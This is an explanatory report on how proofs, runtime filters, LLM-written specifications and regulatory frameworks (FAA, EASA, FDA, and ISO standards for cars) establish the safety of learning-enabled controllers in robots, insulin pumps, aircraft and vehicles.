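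The table includes 240 filtered runs without a collision. If these runs were independent, they would support a 95% confidence upper bound of about 1.2% on the collision rate for this mix of tasks. The barrier proof gives a stronger guarantee, but it covers only contact between two ellipsoids. One encloses the end of the arm. The software fits the other around the obstacle after an object-detection network finds it and a depth camera measures it. The proof therefore does not apply to the robot's elbow or to an obstacle that the network fails to detect.

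This filter would keep the robot's hand away from the child, but a sudden swerve could spill the soup. An engineer could add the acceleration limit of 1 m/s² as a second constraint. At 0.8 m/s, the robot would then need 0.32 m to stop, so the filter would have to start braking at least that far from the child. If it started any closer, no command could satisfy both constraints.

A filter can learn to predict a hazard that nobody can write an equation for. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives an example of a learned filter that prevents a robot from spilling the contents of a bag but also prevents it from lifting the bag. Such a filter's guarantee is only as good as its learned model of how the scene will change. Neither a learned filter nor one based on a written equation would stop the robot from gently serving scalding soup unless someone had accounted for temperature.

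### The model writes the specification

A language model can also decide what the controller has to guarantee. In the system by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, a car keeps its estimated probability of staying safe above a required level while it learns how slippery the road is. A language model converts the user's instructions into the set of safe states, the initial estimate of friction and the rules for updating it. After a drive, a language model uses the recorded data and the user's next instruction to revise these choices. It takes no part in individual steering decisions, so the controller never has to wait for it.

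Wang and colleagues tested this in simulation on an icy road with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat. When the user asked for an aggressive ride and then a cautious one, the car slowed down and stayed closer to the centre of its lane. It remained safe in 96 to 100% of runs.

In another test, the user wrongly insisted that the road was dry. The language models initially estimated friction at 0.82 to 0.90 on average, but the true value was between 0.3 and 0.4. Measurements brought the estimate down to about 0.35, and the car stayed safe in 94 to 100% of runs. On the second drive, with data from the first, two of the models lowered their initial estimates to below 0.6, but DeepSeek-Chat still started at 0.84. All the second runs were safe. Most of the correction therefore came from the measurements rather than the language models.

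The language model can slow this correction by setting too small an uncertainty for its initial estimate. Suppose it starts with a friction estimate of 0.9, the true value is 0.35 and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the initial estimate also has a standard deviation of 0.3, one measurement of 0.35 lowers the estimate to 0.625. With an initial standard deviation of 0.05, the same measurement lowers it only to 0.885, and reaching 0.625 takes 36 such measurements. Wang and colleagues tried both standard deviations in a separate set of simulations without a language model, and report that the controller consistently reached the required safety level in the cases they count as feasible. The theorem itself does not protect against a wrong estimate with too small an uncertainty, because it relies on that estimate.

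This is the only one of the four arrangements in which the language model's general knowledge can account for a hazard that the engineers did not list. For the soup, the model might write a temperature limit, an acceleration limit and a minimum distance from the child. It might also leave out temperature, or treat "quickly" as permission to accept a higher risk of spilling. The controller's proof would still be valid, but it would only show that the controller satisfies the weaker specification.

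### When the formula is wrong

A verifier cannot detect that a formula differs from what the user meant. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a planner given the wrong specification will carry out the wrong task. Software can force the language model to write grammatically valid formulas, but they can still misstate what the user wants.

The rule about visiting C and D before G became the formula

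G(¬g U (c ∧ d))

where G means "always", U means "until", and the small letters mean that the driver has already visited those cities. If a programmer defined c as "the driver is in C now" and d in the same way, no route could satisfy the formula, because the driver would have to be in two cities at once. The grammar is identical in both cases.

Ordinary language can also be ambiguous. The rule "serve the soup only if it is cool and the child is seated or an adult is present" could require cool soup in every case, or it could allow the robot to serve hot soup whenever an adult is present. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes a translation method that preserves such ambiguity, whereas other translators may choose one reading without the user knowing.

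Supporters of these systems reply that people can check the translation. In SafePilot, an expert must approve a formula only once for each set of tasks and rules, and the verifier can then reuse it for any number of plans. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) extends this to users who don't know logic by having them confirm the meaning of the complete specification. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) adds a statistical check to any translator. The software either accepts a formula or declines to translate the request, and conformal prediction limits how often it accepts a wrong formula.

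These methods work well for rules that seldom change, such as a household's limit on serving temperature, but less well for a robot that receives new instructions all day. If one accepted formula in 50 were wrong, a family that made ten requests a day would get a wrong formula about every five days. The statistical limit also assumes that new requests resemble the ones used for calibration. Confirmation by a person is limited because users can confirm what they want but may be wrong about the facts, as the icy-road test shows.

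### When the specification or the model of the world is incomplete

Even a perfect translation covers only the hazards that someone mentioned. D'Agati and colleagues tested this with commands to restart a factory conveyor. Each command came with a list of required conditions, which the software checked before releasing the command. When the list omitted the condition that the line was running, the software released the command every time, even though an operator had paused the line. Once the operator had made that condition compulsory for every restart, the software blocked all such commands. A household robot could also have compulsory rules that no request could remove, but somebody would still have to think of them.

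A proof about a plan also assumes that each step has its expected effect. SafePilot's block-stacking rules describe an arm that never drops a block. If a real arm drops one, every later step starts from a state that the proof does not cover. After each step, a monitor could compare the real state with the expected one, as ModelPlex does for controllers, and stop the robot if they differ.

### When the approval is out of date

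A checker's approval can become wrong before the robot acts. Language models make this more likely because they are slow. In D'Agati and colleagues' example, a planner takes about a second to decide to restart a conveyor and may then have to wait for an operator's confirmation.

In the main test, the restart took effect on a paused line in 567 of 1,100 trials when the check used a copy of the line's state, and in none of 1,100 when it ran inside the controller, as described earlier. The experimenters timed the pauses to cause trouble, so the first result is not an estimate of how often this happens in a factory.

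Sometimes the operator pauses the line and starts it again before the command arrives. A controller that checks only whether the line is running then accepts the old command, which happened in 285 of 1,000 trials. To prevent this, the controller can count changes to the line's state and reject any command based on an earlier count. With this check, the controller accepted no old commands in the 1,000 trials. Some factories may not need the check, but an old restart command could be dangerous after someone has cleared a jam.

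In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how quickly approvals expire in five simulated software systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. They retested actions that were acceptable when first checked, and eight simulation steps later between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer acceptable. Eight steps is two seconds in a system that acts every quarter of a second.

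Their remedy estimates how long each approval will last:

lifetime = distance from the limit ÷ recent change per step

Suppose a network may lose at most 10% of its packets, it is losing 6%, and this figure has recently changed by about 1 percentage point per step. An approval should then last four steps, so the software rejects an action that will take eight. This check reduced expired approvals to between 0 and 1.8%. In the one system examined for side effects, it eliminated expired approvals without lowering average performance. However, Shraga and colleagues call the estimate a heuristic, because conditions can suddenly change faster than they have recently.

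A robot carrying soup has the same problem if the child runs into the kitchen after the checker has approved the route. A filter that measures the child's position at every step can respond, unlike a checker that approved the whole plan in advance.

### Certified controllers and LLM planners compared

| | Certified controller | LLM planner |
|---|---|---|
| Task range | One plant and one specification, such as keeping a safe gap | Almost any request in words, including unexpected ones |
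| Guarantee | Covers every starting state and disturbance in its model | None on its own, only a success rate on similar requests |
| Speed | 60 decisions a second in AlphaAdj | 0.16 seconds for one rating, about a second for the conveyor decision, about a minute for an insulin plan |
| Adaptation to a user | Only within the range that the proof covers | Immediate, from a sentence, but with no proof that the change is safe |

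The two have different strengths, so the practical question is usually how to combine them. Du and Chan conclude that guarantees weaken as the language model gets closer to the physical controls. They find the strongest guarantees where a model works in advance, for example by writing industrial controller code that engineers verify before use. Guarantees are weaker when a model adjusts a certified controller, and weakest for VLAs that issue commands directly, which have almost no guarantee of their own.

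The results with the Franka arm qualify this ranking. The VLAs issued every command, yet the filter prevented all collisions. The robot became less able to finish its tasks, but better demonstrations restored most of that ability. The ranking does hold for hazards that no filter covers. Du and Chan also point out that hardly any research proves the stability of a whole system with a language model in the loop, which they regard as the field's central open problem.

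Speed matters less when the controlled system changes slowly. Du and Chan mention trials in which GPT-4o controlled the climate of a greenhouse with live plants, where a delay of a few seconds makes little difference. Such a delay also matters little for blood glucose, so the main difficulty in controlling insulin is obtaining a guarantee.

Fixed limits on the planner's settings are probably the most promising arrangement for an insulin user. Suppose a manufacturer has proved a controller safe for glucose targets from 100 to 150 mg/dL. If a user mentioned that afternoon's interval training, the planner could raise the target to 150, but it could not choose 75, the average target in the plans that Banerjee and Gupta tested. The proof would still depend on how well the patient model describes exercise. A pregnant user whose doctor recommends a target of 90 could not use that target until someone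 had extended the proof.

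## What evidence do regulators accept?

A regulator would have to approve the insulin controller in that example before a manufacturer could sell it, and the proof would be only part of the evidence. The regulator would also need to know whether the patient model is realistic, whether the pump runs the software that the manufacturer verified, and what happens when a sensor fails. Manufacturers often organise such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that divides a broad safety claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly. A proof can support one narrow claim, while test results, clinical data and engineering records support others.

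### An assurance case for an artificial pancreas

Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, wrote an assurance case for an insulin system that uses a neural network to predict glucose. The top claim is that the controller is safe and effective for the patient. It depends on two narrower claims:

- The dosing algorithm is safe if the glucose predictions are accurate.
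- The prediction network is safe enough. This requires suitable training data, the right requirements, a trained network that meets them, and safe operation once the network is inside the device.

The manufacturer has to specify, for many parts of the argument, whether they concern one patient or a population, because the data, the thresholds and even the network may differ. If the manufacturer personalises the network, it may therefore have to repeat those parts for each user.

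The network takes an hour of glucose, insulin and meal data and predicts glucose for the next 30 minutes. Its root-mean-square error on test data was 3.03 mg/dL, well below the limit of 12. Bagheri and colleagues then used a verifier to check whether the network's predictions followed basic physiology, for example that meals raise glucose and insulin lowers it. Using input ranges from the data and thresholds based on the literature, they found that the network violated every property they checked.

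They next narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some properties held. The results were fragile. For one meal size, the network was guaranteed to predict more than 200 mg/dL if every reading in the past hour was exactly 180, but not if readings could range from 180 to 183. A larger network passed this check but failed another that the smaller one had passed. One proof for the larger network took 16 days.

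The weakest step is the translation of requirements into formulas, which Bagheri and colleagues describe as exact. One formula for the requirement that insulin lowers glucose limits the last prediction after a given dose to at most 230 mg/dL when earlier readings were between 211 and 220. A network that predicted a rise of 10 mg/dL after every dose would satisfy it. Two other requirements, that insulin acts after a delay and that insulin in the blood peaks at a particular time, have the same formula, although the network does not predict blood insulin.

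The data are also weak evidence about dangerous situations. They come from a simulator, and Bagheri and colleagues removed ten of the 30 virtual patients because their records contained negative glucose values. Only 0.11% of the data were low glucose readings, or about 21 hours in 800 days if that percentage refers to the remaining patients. The data included no exercise. The claim about deployment has no supporting evidence, and the argument depends on experts having examined the dosing algorithm's requirements separately.

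A manufacturer could not use this case to get a pump approved, but the case's structure makes the gaps easy to find. A reviewer who saw only the 3.03 mg/dL error, or only the list of proved properties, would have a much better impression of the network than one who read the whole case.

### Aviation

The binding US rules for aircraft systems are general. An applicant must show that a system performs its intended function and does not create an unacceptable hazard. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024), the Federal Aviation Administration expects these rules to be adequate for neural networks that stay fixed in service. But there is no generally accepted way to show that a network complies. Engineers normally trace each part of a program to a requirement, and they cannot do this with a network's weights.

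For now, the FAA settles what evidence it needs project by project, in documents called issue papers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses special conditions, which are binding on the applicant concerned. EASA bases them on its concept papers, which are otherwise guidance. General rules and standards are still in preparation, as EASA (2026) explained to Asia-Pacific regulators in September. The main documents are:

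| Document | Status in late 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, published in March 2024 | Systems that assist people or cooperate with them |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Draft, comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operation without a person present |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications, published in November 2025 | A general framework for trustworthy AI, linked to the EU AI Act |
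| ARP6983 / ED-324, from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE | Draft | Supervised learning only, with no learning in service |

Aviation assigns each function a level from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure has no effect on safety. The joint standard goes no higher than level C, so it excludes the most critical functions. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft by SAE International and EUROCAE, describes this limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee had planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December.

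The FAA and EASA both see a role for formal methods, although neither requires proofs for neural networks. The FAA expects that new assurance methods may include criteria for choosing suitable formal methods. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and Collins Aerospace found that formal methods can support several objectives in EASA's concept paper, including checks of a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. Their example was a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last. Maintenance staff use its output on the ground, so an error is much less urgent than one in a flight controller.

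The most detailed published argument for a critical function comes from FAA-sponsored research, which is not FAA policy. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, consider a hypothetical level A system that aligns an aircraft with the runway after touchdown. Like TaxiNet, its network estimates distance from the centreline and heading from a camera image. The argument has to establish three properties:

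- **Intent.** The requirements correctly and completely describe what the system should do under foreseeable conditions.
- **Correctness.** The network meets those requirements.
- **Innocuity.** Nothing in the network that goes beyond the requirements has an unacceptable effect.

A proof that bounds the network's output would support correctness but would not establish intent, because the requirements might be wrong, as the formulas were in the insulin case.

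Innocuity is the hardest to show, because nobody can divide a network into parts and match each part to a requirement. Paul and colleagues accept that the network will sometimes give a wrong answer for an ordinary image, so they use three cameras and require the flight management system to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. But a low sun might mislead all three cameras in the same way, and their estimates would agree. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet rigorously validate their arguments, and that it is hard to prove that engineers have identified every possible failure.

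A manufacturer can change an approved network only by releasing separate versions. It can retrain the network on data collected in service, but the FAA requires safety assurance for each new version before release. The joint standard excludes systems that keep learning in flight, and the FAA still treats them as a research topic. The FAA says these systems may need new regulations with active monitoring or recurrent certification.

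A Simplex design might help, because engineers could apply existing standards to the backup controller and the switch. An FAA report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), examines this kind of runtime assurance and concludes that certification processes still need significant advances before AI can be safely integrated into safety-critical systems.

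Language models have no general route to approval for use on board aircraft. EASA's proposal leaves generative AI for later, according to *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a repost of the agency's notice by Avionics and Testing Innovations. Language models used on the ground may be easier to approve. EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification, a formal check that it is fit for its purpose, if its users fully and independently verify its output. A language model could then draft controller code, which an engineer would verify in the usual way.

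### Insulin pumps and planned changes

The US FDA set binding rules for automated insulin dosing in December 2019, when it authorised Tandem's Control-IQ and created a device class for similar controllers. Manufacturers must provide clinical data that represent the intended users, a study showing that people can use the device safely, and measures to keep treatment safe when the pump or sensor loses its connection. The rules do not require a mathematical proof, so a manufacturer can submit one only as additional evidence.

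The FDA also issues nonbinding guidance. It published guidance on artificial pancreas systems in 2012, and in 2014 it suggested that infusion pump manufacturers submit assurance cases. According to Bagheri and colleagues, the FDA's most important requirement for artificial pancreas systems is that they not increase the frequency or severity of high and low glucose. This standard is comparative, and people using approved systems still spend some time below 70 mg/dL, so an approved device need not satisfy "glucose never falls below 70". Proving that specification in the Bergman model would not replace a clinical study, because the study also tests whether the model's assumptions hold for real patients.

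A significant change to an approved device normally needs a new submission. Since December 2022, US law has allowed an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews in advance. In its December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that a plan contain three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method and the criteria for release.
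3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

The guidance allows for changes that differ between patients and changes that software makes automatically, so personalisation has a possible route to approval. For example, a plan could let a pump retrain its prediction network each month on the user's data while its insulin limits stay fixed. The pump would install a new network only if the network's error on recent data was small enough and a verifier had proved that more insulin never raises predicted glucose. A proof that takes 21 hours, like the one for the cart-pole, is too slow to run between doses but fast enough for a monthly update.

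Some personalisation does not need such a plan. Omnipod 5, which the FDA cleared in 2022, updates its estimate of a user's insulin needs at each pump change. The FDA reviewed the update rule as part of the product. The daily adjustments that Kashani and colleagues propose could follow the same route if the manufacturer showed that every permitted setting, and every switch between settings, was safe.

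A change control plan has limits for a personalised controller:

- It covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw and that stay within the device's intended use. Extending a pump to pregnant users would probably need a new submission.
- A clinical study can test the update procedure on a sample of patients, but not every network that the procedure will later produce.
- The plan controls changes to the software, not to the patient's body, so the device would still need a check like the biological invariant in GlucOS.

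The device class definition does not depend on the type of algorithm, so a language model that calculated doses and commanded the pump would face the same requirements as any other controller. The hard part would be collecting clinical data that represent open-ended requests. If the planner could choose only from glucose targets that the manufacturer had already tested, most of the existing evidence would still apply, but the manufacturer would have to show that the planner's choices were safe for users.

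### Road vehicles

The main standards for cars are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 26262 addresses malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A neural network that misses a pedestrian may not be malfunctioning in this sense, because it is behaving as it was trained to. ISO 21448 addresses hazards like this, which arise from the limits of a system that has no fault. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, specifically covers AI components, including their training data and the argument for their safety.

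ANSI/UL 4600 uses an assurance case for the whole autonomous vehicle. Bagheri and colleagues found that it was the only standard they reviewed that addressed the evaluation of machine learning, though their review predates ISO/PAS 8800. UL 4600 lists what the assurance case has to cover but sets no threshold for acceptable safety. This flexibility suits a new technology, but two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the same evidence is enough.

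Under US law, manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The federal regulator does not approve a vehicle's AI in advance, but it can investigate defects and require recalls after sale. The European Union requires approval before sale, and its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles combines tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. The US system lets improvements reach drivers sooner, but a dangerous flaw may come to light only after a crash.

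The US and the EU also differ on software updates. A US manufacturer can generally send new software to its cars without federal approval, as long as the cars still meet the standards. In the EU, UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a process for checking whether an update affects anything the authority approved, and to return to the authority if it does. This process works for numbered software versions but poorly for cars that learn individually, since each car would soon have different software. None of these rules provides a separate route for language models, so a manufacturer that used one would have to justify it within the safety argument for the whole vehicle.

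### Approval that continues through a system's life

In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022), Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues propose that regulators approve each use for a specific context and revise these approvals as evidence accumulates. Regulators might first approve a taxiing system for dry runways in daylight, with a pilot ready to take over. They could extend the approval to rain or darkness after further tests, and withdraw that extension after an incident. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides the testing into early, transitional and confirmatory stages, which engineers can repeat when the system or its surroundings change.

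The University of Texas at Austin now leads a project on approving autonomous systems in stages, with researchers from five other universities. *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Levy, 2026) describes three lines of work: recording what designers, operators and users expect of a safe system, verifying components that continue to learn, and finding out how guarantees weaken outside tested conditions. The project is modeled on clinical trials, which start with a small group and expand as evidence accumulates. Bakirtzis and colleagues treat the FDA's procedures as proof that staged approval can work, although regulators could not apply them directly to autonomous systems.

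The approach would suit TaxiNet, which Watson and colleagues found far less reliable in darkness than in bright light. A regulator could approve TaxiNet for daytime use only, but the system would also have to recognise when it was leaving its approved context, for example if it grew dark during a run.

A drug stays the same from one stage of a clinical trial to the next, but developers may change software after every stage, so evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. Small early stages also miss rare failures.

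Withdrawing permission can be dangerous too. A regulator can keep a taxiing system switched off at night, but if it withdraws permission for an insulin pump, the people who depend on the pump need another treatment immediately. Continuous review would also take more of regulators' time, and the FAA had to recruit specialists and plan new training just to oversee ordinary AI projects. The Texas project will test its ideas on shipboard firefighting and underwater mine countermeasures, but success there would not show that a civil regulator could manage thousands of changing products.

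### When the maker withholds its design

All of these routes depend on what the manufacturer discloses. Lamrani (2020), in *Operational Safety Verification of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, argues that commercial pressure can lead companies to conceal how a product works. Examples include Volkswagen's defeat device, which let cars pass emissions tests improperly, and MCAS, the automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX that pilots lacked crucial information about.

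Lamrani reconstructs the controller from recordings of its inputs and outputs in use, which for an insulin pump would be glucose readings and insulin deliveries. The software divides the recordings wherever the controller's behaviour changes, groups similar segments into modes, and estimates the equations for each mode and the conditions for switching between them. This produces a hybrid system that a certifier can compare with the manufacturer's specification. Lamrani tested the method on artificial pancreas systems, including Medtronic's MiniMed 670G.

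Lamrani's group at Arizona State University later developed this into a certification game. According to Skysong Innovations, which markets the university's inventions, the manufacturer looks for the best information to share so that the certifier can assess safety accurately without learning the product's confidential parameters. The certifier extracts a model from this information and uses reachability analysis to check whether it is safe. The two sides repeat the process as needed.

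Recordings from ordinary use could expose a product that behaves differently during official tests, as Volkswagen's cars did. They are less useful for finding a mode that rarely operates. If a mode had a 1 in 10,000 chance of activating on each flight, independent of other flights, recordings of 1,000 flights would have about a 90% chance of missing it. If they missed it, a model extracted from them would not contain the mode, and a reachability proof about that model would not cover it.

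A manufacturer that wants to hide a fault could choose recordings that don't show it, so the certifier would have to collect at least some of the data independently. Even a model built from honestly chosen recordings is only approximate, and the certifier would need a justified bound on its error before applying a proof about the model to the product.

Regulators may not need to reconstruct a controller when they can demand its design. A manufacturer can already give the FDA trade secrets in confidence, and refusing to provide necessary information can delay or prevent approval. Reconstruction would then be more useful after approval, as an independent check that the product in use still matches the design the regulator reviewed.
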